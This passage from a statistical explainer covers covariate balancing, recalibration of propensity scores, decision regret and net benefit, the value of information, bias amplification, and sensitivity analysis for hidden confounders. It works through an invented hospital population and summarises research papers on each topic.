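Several methods use this idea. Kosuke Imai and Marc Ratkovic's covariate balancing propensity score (2014) combines the balance equations with the usual equations of logistic regression. Jens Hainmueller's entropy balancing (2012) has no explicit propensity model. To estimate the effect on people who received the treatment, it weights untreated people as evenly as possible while matching their average traits to the treated group's. Tan shows that this gives the same result as a logistic model fitted with the balance equations for the untreated.

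Balancing can give the right effect even if the propensity model is wrong. Suppose the average treated outcome is a linear combination of the balanced functions, μ₁(X) = β·f(X). The weighted average outcome of the treated is then β times their weighted average of f(X), which balancing has made equal to the population average. The same argument applies to the untreated. In the invented population the outcome is B, so any weights that balance B give an effect of 0. The equal-weights model leaves B unbalanced and has a bias of −0.100, which recalibration cannot reduce because the model is already calibrated. Balancing A and B separately removes the bias, but balancing A alone reproduces the coarse model and its bias of +0.238.

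This protection depends on what the list includes. If the outcome depends on a combination of traits, such as being both old and a smoker, balancing age and smoking separately may not be enough.

### Why relative errors matter

Tan shows that balancing has another advantage over the usual way of fitting a logistic regression. Write g(X) for the log-odds, so that 1/q = 1 + exp(−g). The balance equations for the treated are then the conditions for minimising the average of

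D exp(−g(X)) + (1 − D) g(X).

We can check this by differentiating the loss with respect to a coefficient of the model. The derivative for one person is f(X)(1 − D − D exp(−g)) = f(X)(1 − D/q). This loss has its lowest expected value at the true probability, unlike the loss in Deshpande and Kuleshov's proof.

The usual method, maximum likelihood, minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and modelled probabilities. Tan proves that the expected loss from balancing exceeds its minimum by this same divergence plus an extra term,

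p/q − 1 − log(p/q),

which is zero when q = p and grows quickly when q is too small. Suppose a model gives 0.005 to people whose true probability is 0.05. The divergence is 0.071, the same as for a model that gives 0.32 to people whose true probability is 0.5. Maximum likelihood therefore treats the two errors as equally serious. But the first makes the weights ten times too large and the second only 1.6 times too large. Tan's loss rises by 6.77 for the first error and by 0.19 for the second, about 35 times less.

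Tan shows that, with weighting, the bias in the average outcome under treatment is at most

√E[(p/q − 1)²] × √E[Y(1)²].

For the coarse model in the invented population, this limit is 0.18 and the bias of the treated half is 0.12. Tan also proves that minimising the balancing loss controls the relative error. If q is always at least a fraction a of p, where a is at most one half, then the average of (p/q − 1)² is at most 5/(3a) times the average of the extra term. No such limit exists for the divergence that maximum likelihood minimises.

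In a numerical illustration, Tan makes the true log-odds depend on a normally distributed trait, while the model uses an exponential transformation of that trait. Maximum likelihood, Imai and Ratkovic's method and Tan's equations all give scores that look reasonable in absolute terms. In relative terms, Tan's scores are the most accurate and the maximum likelihood scores are the least accurate, especially where the true scores are small.

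For some datasets, the balance equations have no solution even though maximum likelihood gives an answer. Tan therefore adds a lasso penalty, which favours models with few nonzero coefficients. The penalty allows each trait's weighted average to differ from its population average by up to a chosen amount. It also makes the method usable when there are more traits than people.

### Choosing between the two

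In the only direct comparison on data with genuine overlap, the choice between balancing and recalibration made almost no difference. Rabenseifner and colleagues applied four balancing methods and several versions of recalibration to their drug study, which had 2,000 people and three traits. All the root mean squared errors were between 0.092 and 0.098. Ordinary logistic regression with normalised weights, without recalibration or balancing, had an error of 0.094. With few traits and a reasonable model, there was little left to improve.

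The choice between balancing and recalibration should matter more in harder problems. Balancing suits a researcher who can list the traits that affect the outcome and expects their effects to be roughly linear, because it then works even if the propensity model is wrong. Deshpande and Kuleshov point out that choosing what to balance becomes difficult when there are many traits or when their combinations matter. Recalibration doesn't require such a list. It suits a researcher who has fitted a flexible model to many traits, has data on a few thousand people and intends to use the scores as weights, preferably in a doubly robust estimator.

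Neither procedure can correct for a confounder that the researcher did not record. Gutman and colleagues tested this by deleting one of the four traits in their simulation before fitting the propensity models. Recalibration still brought most of the scores closer to the observed treatment rates, but it generally made the effect estimates worse, most clearly for gradient boosting. This can also happen in the invented population. If B is unrecorded, recalibrating the underconfident model that uses only A moves its outputs from 0.4 and 0.6 to the correct rates of 0.3 and 0.7, but increases the bias from +0.208 to +0.238. When Gutman and colleagues kept the fourth trait but added random noise to it, recalibration consistently improved the estimates.

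## What do wrong probabilities cost a decision-maker?

Wrong probabilities harm a decision-maker only when they lead to a different decision than the correct ones would. Inverse probability weighting uses the exact value of every propensity score, but a yes/no decision depends only on whether a probability is above or below some threshold. An error of 0.1 can therefore change one decision without affecting another.

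### When to act

Suppose a hospital pharmacist must choose whether to prepare each patient's dose before the doctors decide on treatment. A dose that is ready when the patient needs it saves a delay, which is worth b. A dose prepared for a patient who goes untreated is wasted, which costs h. If p is the probability of treatment, the expected gain from preparing the dose is

pb − (1 − p)h = (b + h)(p − t), where t = h / (b + h).

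The pharmacist should therefore prepare the dose when the probability of treatment is at least t. This threshold depends only on the ratio of b to h. It is 0.5 if a delay and a wasted dose are equally bad, and 0.2 if a delay is four times as bad.

By the same formula, preparing a dose when p is below t, or not preparing one when p is above t, loses (b + h)|p − t|. This loss is small for patients close to the threshold, because the two options are almost equally good for them.

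Regret is the expected utility lost by acting on the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. The table gives the average regret per patient in the invented population, in units of b + h, for a pharmacist who prepares a dose whenever the model's output is at least t.

| Threshold | Patients who should have a dose ready | Regret, coarse model | Regret, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
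| 0.15 | Everyone | 0 | 0.0125 |
| 0.30 | B only, A only, both | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.35 | B only, A only, both | 0.0125 | 0 |
| 0.50 | A only, both | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | Nobody | 0 | 0.0125 |

At a threshold of 0.5, neither model causes any loss, although the coarse model is wrong about every patient. At 0.35, the coarse model's output of 0.3 leads the pharmacist to skip patients with only B, whose true probability is 0.4. This loses 0.05 for each of these patients, who make up a quarter of the population. At 0.15, every patient should have a dose ready, but the overconfident model gives 0.1 to patients with neither fact. The pharmacist skips them and again loses 0.05 for each, and they are also a quarter of the population.

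The Brier score averages over all these decisions. If the true probability is p and the output is q, the decision is wrong only for thresholds between p and q. The loss grows from zero at p to |p − q| at q, forming a triangle with area (p − q)²/2. Averaged over thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, regret is half the mean squared error against the true probabilities. This average regret is 0.005 for the coarse model and 0.0025 for the overconfident one. The overconfident model is better on average, but a pharmacist with a threshold of 0.15 should prefer the coarse model.

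### Calibration regret and grouping regret

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, a later paper by Perez-Lebel and colleagues, splits regret into two parts that match the two repairable parts of the Brier score. Calibration regret is the loss from using the model's output as it stands instead of the recalibrated output. Among cases with output q, where the calibration curve has height c(q), it equals

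(b + h) |c(q) − t| if q and c(q) are on opposite sides of t, and 0 otherwise.

Grouping regret is the remaining gap between acting on the recalibrated output and acting on the true probabilities. At a threshold of 0.15, all of the overconfident model's regret is calibration regret, because its output of 0.1 is below the threshold and the true rate of 0.2 is above it. At a threshold of 0.35, all of the coarse model's regret is grouping regret, because recalibration would leave its outputs unchanged.

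A miscalibrated model can have zero calibration regret for a particular decision. The overconfident model, for example, has none at thresholds of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.5. Only a calibrated model has zero calibration regret at every threshold, because if c(q) differs from q, a threshold halfway between them leads to the wrong decision and a loss. For the overconfident model's output of 0.1, that threshold is 0.15.

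### Decisions that use only the score

Someone who sees only the model's output has to treat all cases with the same output alike. The average gain from acting on those cases is (b + h)(c(q) − t), because their average true probability is c(q). Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that acting when c(q) is at least t therefore maximizes expected utility among rules based on the output alone. This means recalibrating the output and then applying the usual threshold.

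When the calibration curve never decreases, moving the threshold leads to the same decisions as recalibrating. The decision-maker finds the output at which the curve reaches t and uses that as the new threshold. With the overconfident model and t = 0.15, the threshold drops to 0.1, so every patient has a dose ready. Both methods need an estimate of the calibration curve, so moving the threshold is no easier than recalibrating.

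Moving the threshold fails if the curve goes down anywhere. The model that swaps the outputs for patients with only A and patients with only B has a regret of 0.05 at t = 0.5. The best single threshold on its outputs halves this to 0.025, but recalibration removes it. Neither method reduces grouping regret. With the coarse model at t = 0.35, the pharmacist can only prepare doses for all the patients scored 0.3 or for none of them, and preparing them for all would triple the loss.

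*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) uses this difference to diagnose models that predict the results of actions. Bradley–Terry training fits a model to comparisons between pairs of options. In the paper's decision audit, the system takes an action if the predicted probability of a hazard is at or below a threshold. The audit measures utility first with the threshold chosen before training, then with a new one chosen using true outcomes from held-out cases. If training inflated the probabilities but preserved their order, the model loses utility only with the old threshold. A loss that remains with the new threshold suggests that training damaged the ranking.

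Perfect calibration is unrealistic, but a small calibration error can cause only a small loss of utility. Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026) prove this in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* for utilities between 0 and 1. If the average absolute gap between a model's outputs and the event frequencies is ε, someone who treats the outputs as true probabilities gets expected utility within 2ε of the best rule based on the outputs alone. The factor of 2 arises because the utility expected under the model can differ from the actual utility by up to ε for each of the two rules being compared. The overconfident model has an average gap of 0.05, so its regret is at most 0.10. Its largest regret is about 0.025, at a threshold just above 0.1.

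A decision-maker would rather know the actual worst loss than a loose upper bound on it. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies calibration decision loss, the largest improvement that adjusting the outputs could bring for any decision problem with bounded stakes. Nobody can estimate it from a finite sample if every adjustment is allowed. When the outputs are continuous, an analyst may never see the same output twice, and an unrestricted adjustment can treat each output separately. Requiring the adjustments to be smooth doesn't help, because a smooth adjustment with tiny wiggles can still cross a threshold any number of times.

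Restricting the adjustments to increasing functions makes the loss estimable. Gopalan and colleagues also show that isotonic regression performs nearly as well as the best increasing adjustment for all these decision problems at once. This gives a theoretical reason for a method that people already use, and means the person who recalibrates a model need not know what decisions others will base on it. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) instead introduces a calibration measure that analysts can estimate from a small sample and that bounds the harm to any decision-maker who uses the predictions.

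### How much regret does grouping loss cause?

Calibration regret follows exactly from the calibration curve, but grouping regret does not follow exactly from grouping loss. The same variance of true probabilities can be harmless if they are all on one side of the threshold and costly if they are on both. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore derive limits. Write GL for the variance of the true probabilities among cases with output q, and c for their average. The grouping regret among these cases is at least

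(b + h) × max(0, GL − V),

where V is c(t − c) if c is below t and (1 − c)(c − t) otherwise. V is the largest variance that is possible without any regret. When c is below t, for example, this variance occurs if some cases have a true probability of 0 and the rest have exactly t. Any larger variance forces some of the true probabilities above t.

The regret is at most

½ (b + h) × (√(GL + (c − t)²) − |c − t|).

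The grouping loss is 0.01 for the patients the coarse model scores at 0.3. The table gives the regret within this group, so its figures are twice the averages over everyone.

| Threshold | Lower limit | Actual regret | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |

At a threshold of 0.35, V is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, which is more than the grouping loss, so the lower limit is zero even though the actual regret is 0.025. A lower limit of zero is therefore not evidence that a model is safe to use. At a threshold of 0.3, which equals the group's treatment rate, any grouping loss must cause some regret. The upper limit there is half the square root of the grouping loss, so even a modest grouping loss can cause substantial regret.

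Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate grouping regret as the midpoint between the limits. At 0.35 this gives about 0.015, well below the true 0.025. With real data, the calculated upper limit can also be too low, because the measured grouping loss is only a lower bound.

### Experiments with hate-speech detectors

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested whether these estimates predict how much a model's decisions can be improved. They took six language models that other researchers had trained to detect hate speech and applied them to 14 datasets. A platform that uses such a model weighs the harm of missing hate speech against the harm of wrongly flagging a post. The researchers varied the relative size of these harms to produce 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99.

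They then applied nine methods for improving the models. Five were forms of recalibration. One, which they call fine-tuning, retrained the last layer of the network. Two were versions of stacking, which trains a new model on the old model's output and its internal representation of the text. The last was their own correction, a form of multicalibration that recalibrates separately within each of the regions they use to measure grouping loss.

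The estimated calibration regret predicted the gain from isotonic recalibration well (r² = 0.88 across models, datasets and thresholds). The usual measures of calibration error predicted it very poorly because they don't depend on the decision threshold, and a model can be badly miscalibrated in a range of outputs that does not affect the decision.

Estimated grouping regret predicted the further gain from fine-tuning, stacking or regional correction after isotonic recalibration with an r² of about 0.5, while the Brier score and the usual calibration errors all had an r² of 0.1 or less. Recalibration was therefore usually enough where estimated grouping regret was close to zero, and the more demanding methods tended to help where it was large. The estimate still left much of the variation in gains unexplained, and the gains were often larger than estimated, which fits with an estimator that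 misses part of the grouping loss. The sum of estimated calibration regret and grouping regret had an r² of 0.83 for the total gain from fine-tuning, compared with 0.6 for calibration regret alone.

Isotonic regression gave larger gains than the other four recalibration methods, including more sophisticated ones, and was at least ten times faster. Fine-tuning and stacking gained more, but stacking with boosted trees took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. The regional correction took little computing time but gave smaller gains. On average, fine-tuning, stacking and the regional correction improved most on recalibration at thresholds near 0.5.

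These experiments cover a single task, and most of the models were tested on data unlike their training data, where grouping loss is likely to be large. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* covers tables, images and text, with models from decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. It reports that models that were already calibrated tended to be fairly well calibrated within subgroups too, without further correction. Multicalibration mainly helped poorly calibrated models. Estimating the regret first, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues propose, therefore makes more sense than applying the correction by default.

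### Net benefit

Medical researchers reached similar conclusions earlier, using a measure called net benefit. A paper by Pauker and Kassirer brought the link between a threshold and the costs of errors into medical decision-making in 1975. A doctor who orders a biopsy when the risk of cancer is at least 20% is in effect treating one detected cancer as worth four unnecessary biopsies. Net benefit uses this ratio to combine the two kinds of result. If TP is the number of people with the event whom the rule selects, FP the number without the event whom it selects, and N the total number of people,

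net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t).

Net benefit equals the average gain from following the rule, in units of the benefit b. Researchers compare it with the net benefit of two default strategies: treating everybody, and treating nobody, which always has a net benefit of zero. They call a model harmful if it does worse than either default.

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, simulated the effect of miscalibration on net benefit. For each setting, they generated 500,000 people, calculated their true risks, and then distorted the log-odds by shifting, stretching or shrinking them, which leaves the ranking of people unchanged. Miscalibration always reduced net benefit, but less so when the model separated events from non-events well or when the threshold was close to the overall event rate.

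Some miscalibrated models were harmful when they underestimated risk at thresholds below the event rate or overestimated it at thresholds above it. The overconfident model in the invented population makes both errors. At a threshold of 0.15, preparing a dose for everyone has a net benefit of 0.412, compared with 0.397 for following the model. At 0.85, the model's net benefit is −0.083, so the pharmacist would do better to prepare no doses. Models whose predicted risks were too close to the average never did worse than the default strategies in the simulations.

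Van Calster and Vickers found the same pattern in a model that predicts whether lymph nodes contain only benign tissue after chemotherapy for testicular cancer, in which case surgery has no benefit. They developed it on 150 patients in Norway, 52% of whom had only benign tissue, and tested it on 315 patients in Indiana, 27% of whom did. The predictions were too extreme for the Indiana patients. At thresholds up to 0.15, the model did worse than classifying everyone as benign, and between 0.65 and 0.90 it did worse than classifying nobody as benign. Recalibration removed both problems.

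Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues prove in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* that this repair always works in principle. Every group that a calibrated model selects has an event rate of at least the threshold t, so treating it loses nothing on average. Every group the model leaves out has a rate below t, so treating it would lose something on average. A calibrated model therefore does at least as well as treating everyone or treating no one.

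They conclude that researchers should aim for calibration, not correct specification. They consider correct specification unattainable outside "utopia" and think pursuing it is likely to encourage complicated models that fit noise. This is reasonable advice for small medical datasets, but the guarantee is modest. A model that gives everyone a probability of 0.5 also meets it, because following that model means treating everyone or no one. In one of their simulations, the true model had a higher net benefit than the recalibrated one.

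### Average losses and individual choices

According to ICLR Blogposts' article on calibrated probabilities, calibration lets people estimate the average loss from a decision rule without seeing any outcomes, but it does not make the decisions about individual cases good.

The pharmacist's decisions at a threshold of 0.35 illustrate both parts of this argument. The table gives the average gain per patient compared with preparing no doses, in units of b + h.

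| Model | Gain expected from the model's outputs | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Coarse | 0.1750 | 0.1750 |
| Overconfident | 0.2125 | 0.1875 |

The coarse model accurately forecasts a gain that is smaller than it could be, while the overconfident model leads to the best possible decisions but exaggerates their value. Calibration provides two guarantees, which Gopalan and colleagues call "no surprises" (the expected loss matches the actual loss) and "no regrets" (no other way of using the outputs would do better). For yes/no events, *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) shows that a model is calibrated exactly when "no surprises" holds for every possible weighting of the two kinds of error.

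In the article's main example, a bank lends to customers whose predicted probability of default is low enough. With a calibrated model, the bank can work out the most profitable threshold and forecast its profit before any customer repays or defaults. The bank lends too little if the model overestimates the probability of default and too much if the model underestimates it.

Calibration does not ensure good individual decisions, as the article shows with a classifier that hands uncertain cases to a human. Suppose the classifier is right about half of all images, and a calibrated score gives 0.6 to half the images and 0.4 to the rest. Keeping only the first half raises its accuracy to 60%. A score of 0.5 for every image is also calibrated, but gives no way to choose which images to keep. Now suppose a miscalibrated score gives 0.9 to the half of the images on which the classifier is 80% accurate,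 and 0.7 to the half on which it is 20% accurate. With outcome data to set the threshold, someone could keep only the first half and get 80% accuracy. Without such data, someone who wanted 80% accuracy would trust the scores, keep every image because they average 0.8, and get 50%.

The article goes a little too far when it calls calibration and the ability to separate cases "orthogonal", since calibration rules out the harmful decisions that Van Calster and Vickers found. But the "no regrets" guarantee compares only rules that use the score. Collina and colleagues call this "the catch", because the guarantee doesn't cover a doctor who has also examined the patient. At a threshold of 0.35, a pharmacist who could see fact B in the patient's file would make better decisions than the coarse model's outputs allow.

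## What changes when the model leaves out relevant information?

A prediction model that leaves out fact B can still be correct given the facts it uses, but it is less informative, and its outputs become wrong if the share of patients with B changes. Leaving out B does more harm in effect estimation. If B influences both the treatment and the outcome, the estimated effect is biased, and modeling treatment more accurately from the remaining facts does not remove the bias.

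### The value of free information

Two probabilities for the same event can both be correct relative to the evidence each is based on, so it is not obvious why anyone should prefer the one based on more evidence. The philosopher A. J. Ayer raised this problem in 1957 with the example of a bet on a racehorse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey is riding, and another given that fact and many others, but anyone would rather bet using the second.

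In a three-page note in 1967, I. J. Good proved that making a free observation before choosing never lowers expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who asked why we are more satisfied with a probability that takes more details into account.

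The pharmacist example from the previous section shows how the proof works. Suppose the threshold for preparing a dose is 0.35, and the coarse model gives a patient without A a 0.3 probability of treatment. With only this information, the best choice is to prepare nothing, for a gain of 0. If the pharmacist first checks for fact B, there is a 50% chance that the patient has it. The probability of treatment is then 0.4, and preparing the dose gains 0.05 in units of b + h. Otherwise the probability is 0.2 and the pharmacist prepares nothing. Checking therefore raises the average gain by 0.025, which equals the coarse model's regret for these patients.

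After any observation, the decision-maker can still take the action that seemed best beforehand. Choosing the best action for each result therefore does at least as well on average, and strictly better if some result would change the choice. At a threshold of 0.5, knowing B doesn't help the pharmacist, because 0.2 and 0.4 are both below the threshold. This is guaranteed only on average. For example, of the patients for whom the pharmacist prepares a dose because they have B but not A, 60% go untreated.

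In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow set out the proof's assumptions. The observation must use no money, time or other resources, and it must not affect the events the decision depends on. The decision-maker must maximise expected utility and update by conditionalization, which means replacing each probability with the probability given what was learned.

Their first counterexample is an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can tell the direction only to within one step, so if the hand is at 53, it could be at 52, 53 or 54 for all they know. Two of these are even, so the glance makes "even" two-thirds likely when the true number is odd. When the true number is even, the glance makes "odd" two-thirds likely. Suppose bets on "odd" and on "even" each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar. Anyone who looks first will buy the losing bet, and can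 work this out in advance. The example relies on the disputed claim that people can receive evidence through perception without knowing exactly what that evidence is. Bradley and Steele show a different problem in *Can free evidence be bad*, which is that the theorem does not extend to people whose probabilities are imprecise.

A more practical limitation for statistical models is that the theorem assumes the probabilities are known. When they are estimated from a small sample, adding a relevant variable can make the model worse.

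### Experts who know more than the model

A hospital usually keeps a doctor in charge of a decision because the doctor may know something that the model does not use. Jessica Hullman remarks in a blog post on calibration and decisions that if we wanted experts to trust the predictions blindly, we could just automate the decision. The "no regrets" guarantee of calibration does not cover experts who have such additional knowledge.

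Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, study an expert who sees facts the model doesn't use, forms an opinion, and then receives the model's probability. They assume that a rational expert follows an ordered rule, meaning that an expert who would act at one pair of probabilities, their own and the model's, would also act if both were higher. They prove that in some cases every ordered rule is worse than the best possible rule, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. This holds even when the model gives the exact probability of the event given all the information it uses.

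A small change to the invented population shows why. Suppose the pharmacist sees only fact B and the coarse model uses only fact A. Suppose also that the probability of treatment is 0.35 for patients with neither fact, 0.25 with B only, 0.45 with A only and 0.95 with both. The coarse model's outputs stay the same, as do the pharmacist's estimates of 0.4 without B and 0.6 with it. But among patients without A, those with B are less likely to receive the treatment. At a threshold of 0.3, the pharmacist should prepare a dose for patients with neither fact and skip those with only B. No ordered rule does this, because the model gives both groups 0.3 and the pharmacist is more confident about the patients with B. The best ordered rule loses 0.0125 per patient on average.

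This problem does not arise in the original population, because each fact raises the probability of treatment whether or not the other is present. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez use the term "alignment" for the property that the event never becomes less likely when the model's and the expert's probabilities both rise. If it becomes less likely by at most α, some ordered rule comes within α(b + 1.5h) of the best rule. They show that recalibrating the model separately for each level of the expert's confidence is enough for alignment. In the changed population, this would give the pharmacist 0.35 and 0.45 for patients without B, and 0.25 and 0.95 for patients with B. However, the expert has to state an opinion before the model gives its probability.

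They looked for evidence in existing data on 471 Americans who did four tasks with a classifier's help, such as recognising cities in photographs or sarcasm in online comments. Seeing the classifier's confidence improved people's judgements in every task. But people with this help beat the classifier alone only in the cities task, which had the closest alignment. This is weak evidence, since the tasks differed in many other ways.

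In their later experiment, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), the researchers controlled alignment directly. Participants guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 after seeing 21 of the cards and a model's perfectly calibrated probability that the card was red. In the group with the poorest alignment, the cards people saw tended to understate the share of red cards in the pile when it was above the model's probability and overstate it when it was below. Participants whose first guess was wrong were at least 15 percentage points more likely to correct it in the better-aligned groups. However, the researchers produced this difference by changing which cards people saw. When they kept the cards the same and recalibrated the model within levels of participants' confidence, the gain was only about 2 percentage points.

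Alignment may also make it easier for people to learn how to use a model. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) considers an expert who sees the outcome after every decision. With perfect alignment, the expert needs to learn only one threshold on the model's output for each level of their own confidence, so the number of different outputs no longer slows learning. The expert might otherwise have to learn the right action separately for every combination of confidence and output.

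### When the omitted factor changes

The coarse model gives 0.3 to patients without A because half of them have B. If that share rises to 80%, perhaps because the hospital starts to admit sicker patients, their treatment rate becomes

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.36.

The coarse model is now wrong, even though the doctors treat each type of patient exactly as before. A model that uses both facts is still correct, because the shift changes only the number of patients of each type.

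As a result, the pharmacist with a threshold of 0.35 loses more by skipping every patient without A. The loss per patient in that group rises from 0.025 to 0.04, because more of them now have a 0.4 chance of treatment. Recalibrating the coarse model on new data would raise its output for this group to 0.36, and the pharmacist would prepare a dose for all of them. The loss would then fall to 0.03, which comes from the doses prepared for patients with neither fact.

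A coarse model's calibration therefore depends on the unmeasured mix of patients behind each output. A model calibrated in one hospital or year may not be calibrated in another where the mix differs. Adding B protects against changes in the share of patients with B, but not against changes in how doctors treat each type of patient or in unrecorded factors.

### Hidden confounders

Now suppose researchers want to estimate the treatment's effect on returns to hospital, but nobody recorded B. The coarse model is then the best possible propensity model, and it passes any test that uses only A and D. The weighting and doubly robust estimates are still +0.238, although the true effect is 0, because patients with the same A differ in a way that affects both their treatment and outcome.

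More data on A, D and Y would not reveal the problem either. A population with no hidden confounder, in which the treatment really raises the return rate by 0.238 and A lowers it by 0.095, would produce the same data. Researchers can choose between these two explanations only with knowledge from outside the data.

Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, give an example of this kind of mistake from medicine. A 1990 review of observational studies concluded that the data strongly supported the idea that dietary carotenoids reduce the risk of lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among the men who received beta carotene, a carotenoid. Zhao and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the earlier studies did not control enough for confounding,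 since people who take vitamin supplements already tend to be healthier and better off.

### Why adjusting for A increases the bias

Without adjustment, the estimated effect is 0.20. Adjusting for A raises it to 0.238, even though A is a real cause of treatment and the adjustment uses exactly the right scores. A does not affect whether patients return to hospital and is unrelated to B, so it was not a source of bias.

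Whether a patient receives the treatment depends on A, B and chance. The variation due to A and chance is harmless because it works like randomisation, but the variation due to B causes the bias. Holding A fixed removes some of the harmless variation, so B accounts for a larger share of the remaining variation.

For a yes/no treatment D, the share of treated patients with B minus the share of untreated patients with B equals the covariance of B and D divided by the variance of D. In the whole population, this difference is 0.05/0.25 = 0.20. Among patients with the same A, the covariance is still 0.05, but the variance of D is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the difference is 0.05/0.21 ≈ 0.238.

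The effect grows as A becomes a better predictor of treatment. Suppose doctors treat 5% of patients with neither fact, 25% with only B, 75% with only A and 95% with both. B still adds 20 percentage points and the unadjusted bias is still 0.20, but the bias after adjusting for A is now 0.392. Judea Pearl states the general pattern in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (2012): any remaining bias grows as researchers predict more accurately who gets the treatment. Pearl credits the discovery to two earlier papers, which proved that adjusting for an instrumental variable always amplifies any remaining bias in linear models. An instrumental variable is roughly one that affects treatment but is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome.

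Ding, VanderWeele and Robins extend the result to a much wider class of models in *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (2017), but they also show exceptions. One arises when B influences the doctors only if A is absent. Suppose the doctors treat 40% of patients with neither fact, 60% of those with only B, and 90% of all those with A. The unadjusted estimate is then 0.119 and the adjusted one is 0.10.

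This is a warning for anyone who selects variables for a propensity model by how well they predict treatment, as automatic methods usually do. According to *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020), methods that favour strong predictors of treatment with weak links to the outcome are at "grave risk" of amplifying bias. But leaving A out is safe only if it has no link to the outcome. If A also affected returns to hospital, omitting it would introduce a different bias, and researchers would have to judge which is larger.

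### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Researchers can't test whether there is a hidden confounder, but they can use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong one would have to be to change their conclusion. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues carried out the first formal sensitivity analysis in 1959, after Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain why smokers get lung cancer more often. They calculated that the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the link. Few people thought this likely, so the calculation strengthened the case that smoking causes lung cancer.

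Modern versions limit how much the hidden factor can change the odds of treatment. In 1987 Rosenbaum proposed a limit Γ on the ratio of treatment odds between any two people with the same X. In the invented population with B hidden, two patients without A can have odds of 1/4 and 2/3, and two with A can have odds of 3/2 and 4. Both ratios are 8/3, so Γ must be at least 8/3 to allow for B.

Tan's 2006 version instead compares each person's odds with the odds given X alone, which researchers can estimate. The ratio must lie between 1/Λ and Λ. Patients without A have overall odds of 3/7. Those who also lack B have odds of 1/4, which are lower by a factor of 12/7, and those with B have odds of 2/3, which are higher by a factor of 14/9. The same two factors appear in reverse among patients with A, so Λ must be at least 12/7, or about 1.71. Zhao and colleagues show that a hidden factor that satisfies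 Tan's limit with Λ also satisfies Rosenbaum's with Λ², and that one that satisfies Rosenbaum's with Γ and fits the observed data also satisfies Tan's with Λ = Γ.

Tan's limit suits weighting because it directly limits the weights. A treated patient without A has an estimated score of 0.3 and a weight of 3.33. If Λ is 12/7, the true probability could be between 0.2 and 0.42, so the correct weight is between 2.36 and 5. To find the highest possible average outcome under treatment, Zhao and colleagues give the largest allowed weight to every treated patient who returned to hospital and the smallest to every treated patient who did not, then divide by the sum of the weights. Swapping the largest and smallest weights gives the lowest average. Repeating the calculation for untreated patients gives the range of possible effects.

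To allow for sampling error, they resample the data many times, compute the range each time and use the outer percentiles of its endpoints as a confidence interval. In their simulations, these intervals had lower coverage than intended when some scores were close to 0, which also makes weighting unstable.

### Sharp bounds

*Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) points out that this range is valid but wider than it needs to be, because some of the weights it allows contradict the data. For each value of X, the correct weights of the treated patients have to add up to the total number of patients with that value. At the top of the range for Λ = 12/7, the treated patients without A count as 247 people and those with A as 214, but the example has 200 patients without A and 200 with A.

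For a yes/no outcome, the sharp bounds (the narrowest that the data and the assumption allow) can be calculated by hand with a formula from *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding* (Dorn, Guo and Kallus, 2021). Among the treated patients without A, two-thirds return to hospital and one-third do not. Nobody knows how the untreated patients would have fared with the treatment, but Tan's limit implies that each outcome would have been between 1/Λ and Λ times as common among them as among the treated.

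If Λ is 12/7, at most 1/3 × 12/7 = 4/7 of the untreated would have stayed out of hospital, so at least 3/7 would have returned. Since doctors treat 30% of the patients without A, the lowest possible return rate if all of them received the treatment is

0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.5.

The same steps for patients with A give 0.5 too. By symmetry, the highest possible return rate without treatment is also 0.5, so the lowest possible effect is 0. The table gives the range of possible effects for several values of Λ.

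| Λ | Range from Zhao and colleagues' method | Sharp range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| 1.25 | 0.131 to 0.339 | 0.148 to 0.310 |
| 1.5 | 0.042 to 0.417 | 0.064 to 0.359 |
| 12/7 | −0.024 to 0.470 | 0 to 0.389 |
| 2 | −0.100 to 0.527 | −0.081 to 0.419 |

The sharp range first includes 0 when Λ reaches 12/7, the actual strength of B. The true effect is at the end of the range because B completely determines the outcome and so causes as much bias as a factor of its strength can. A hidden factor that influenced the doctors as much but had a weaker link to the outcome would cause less bias.

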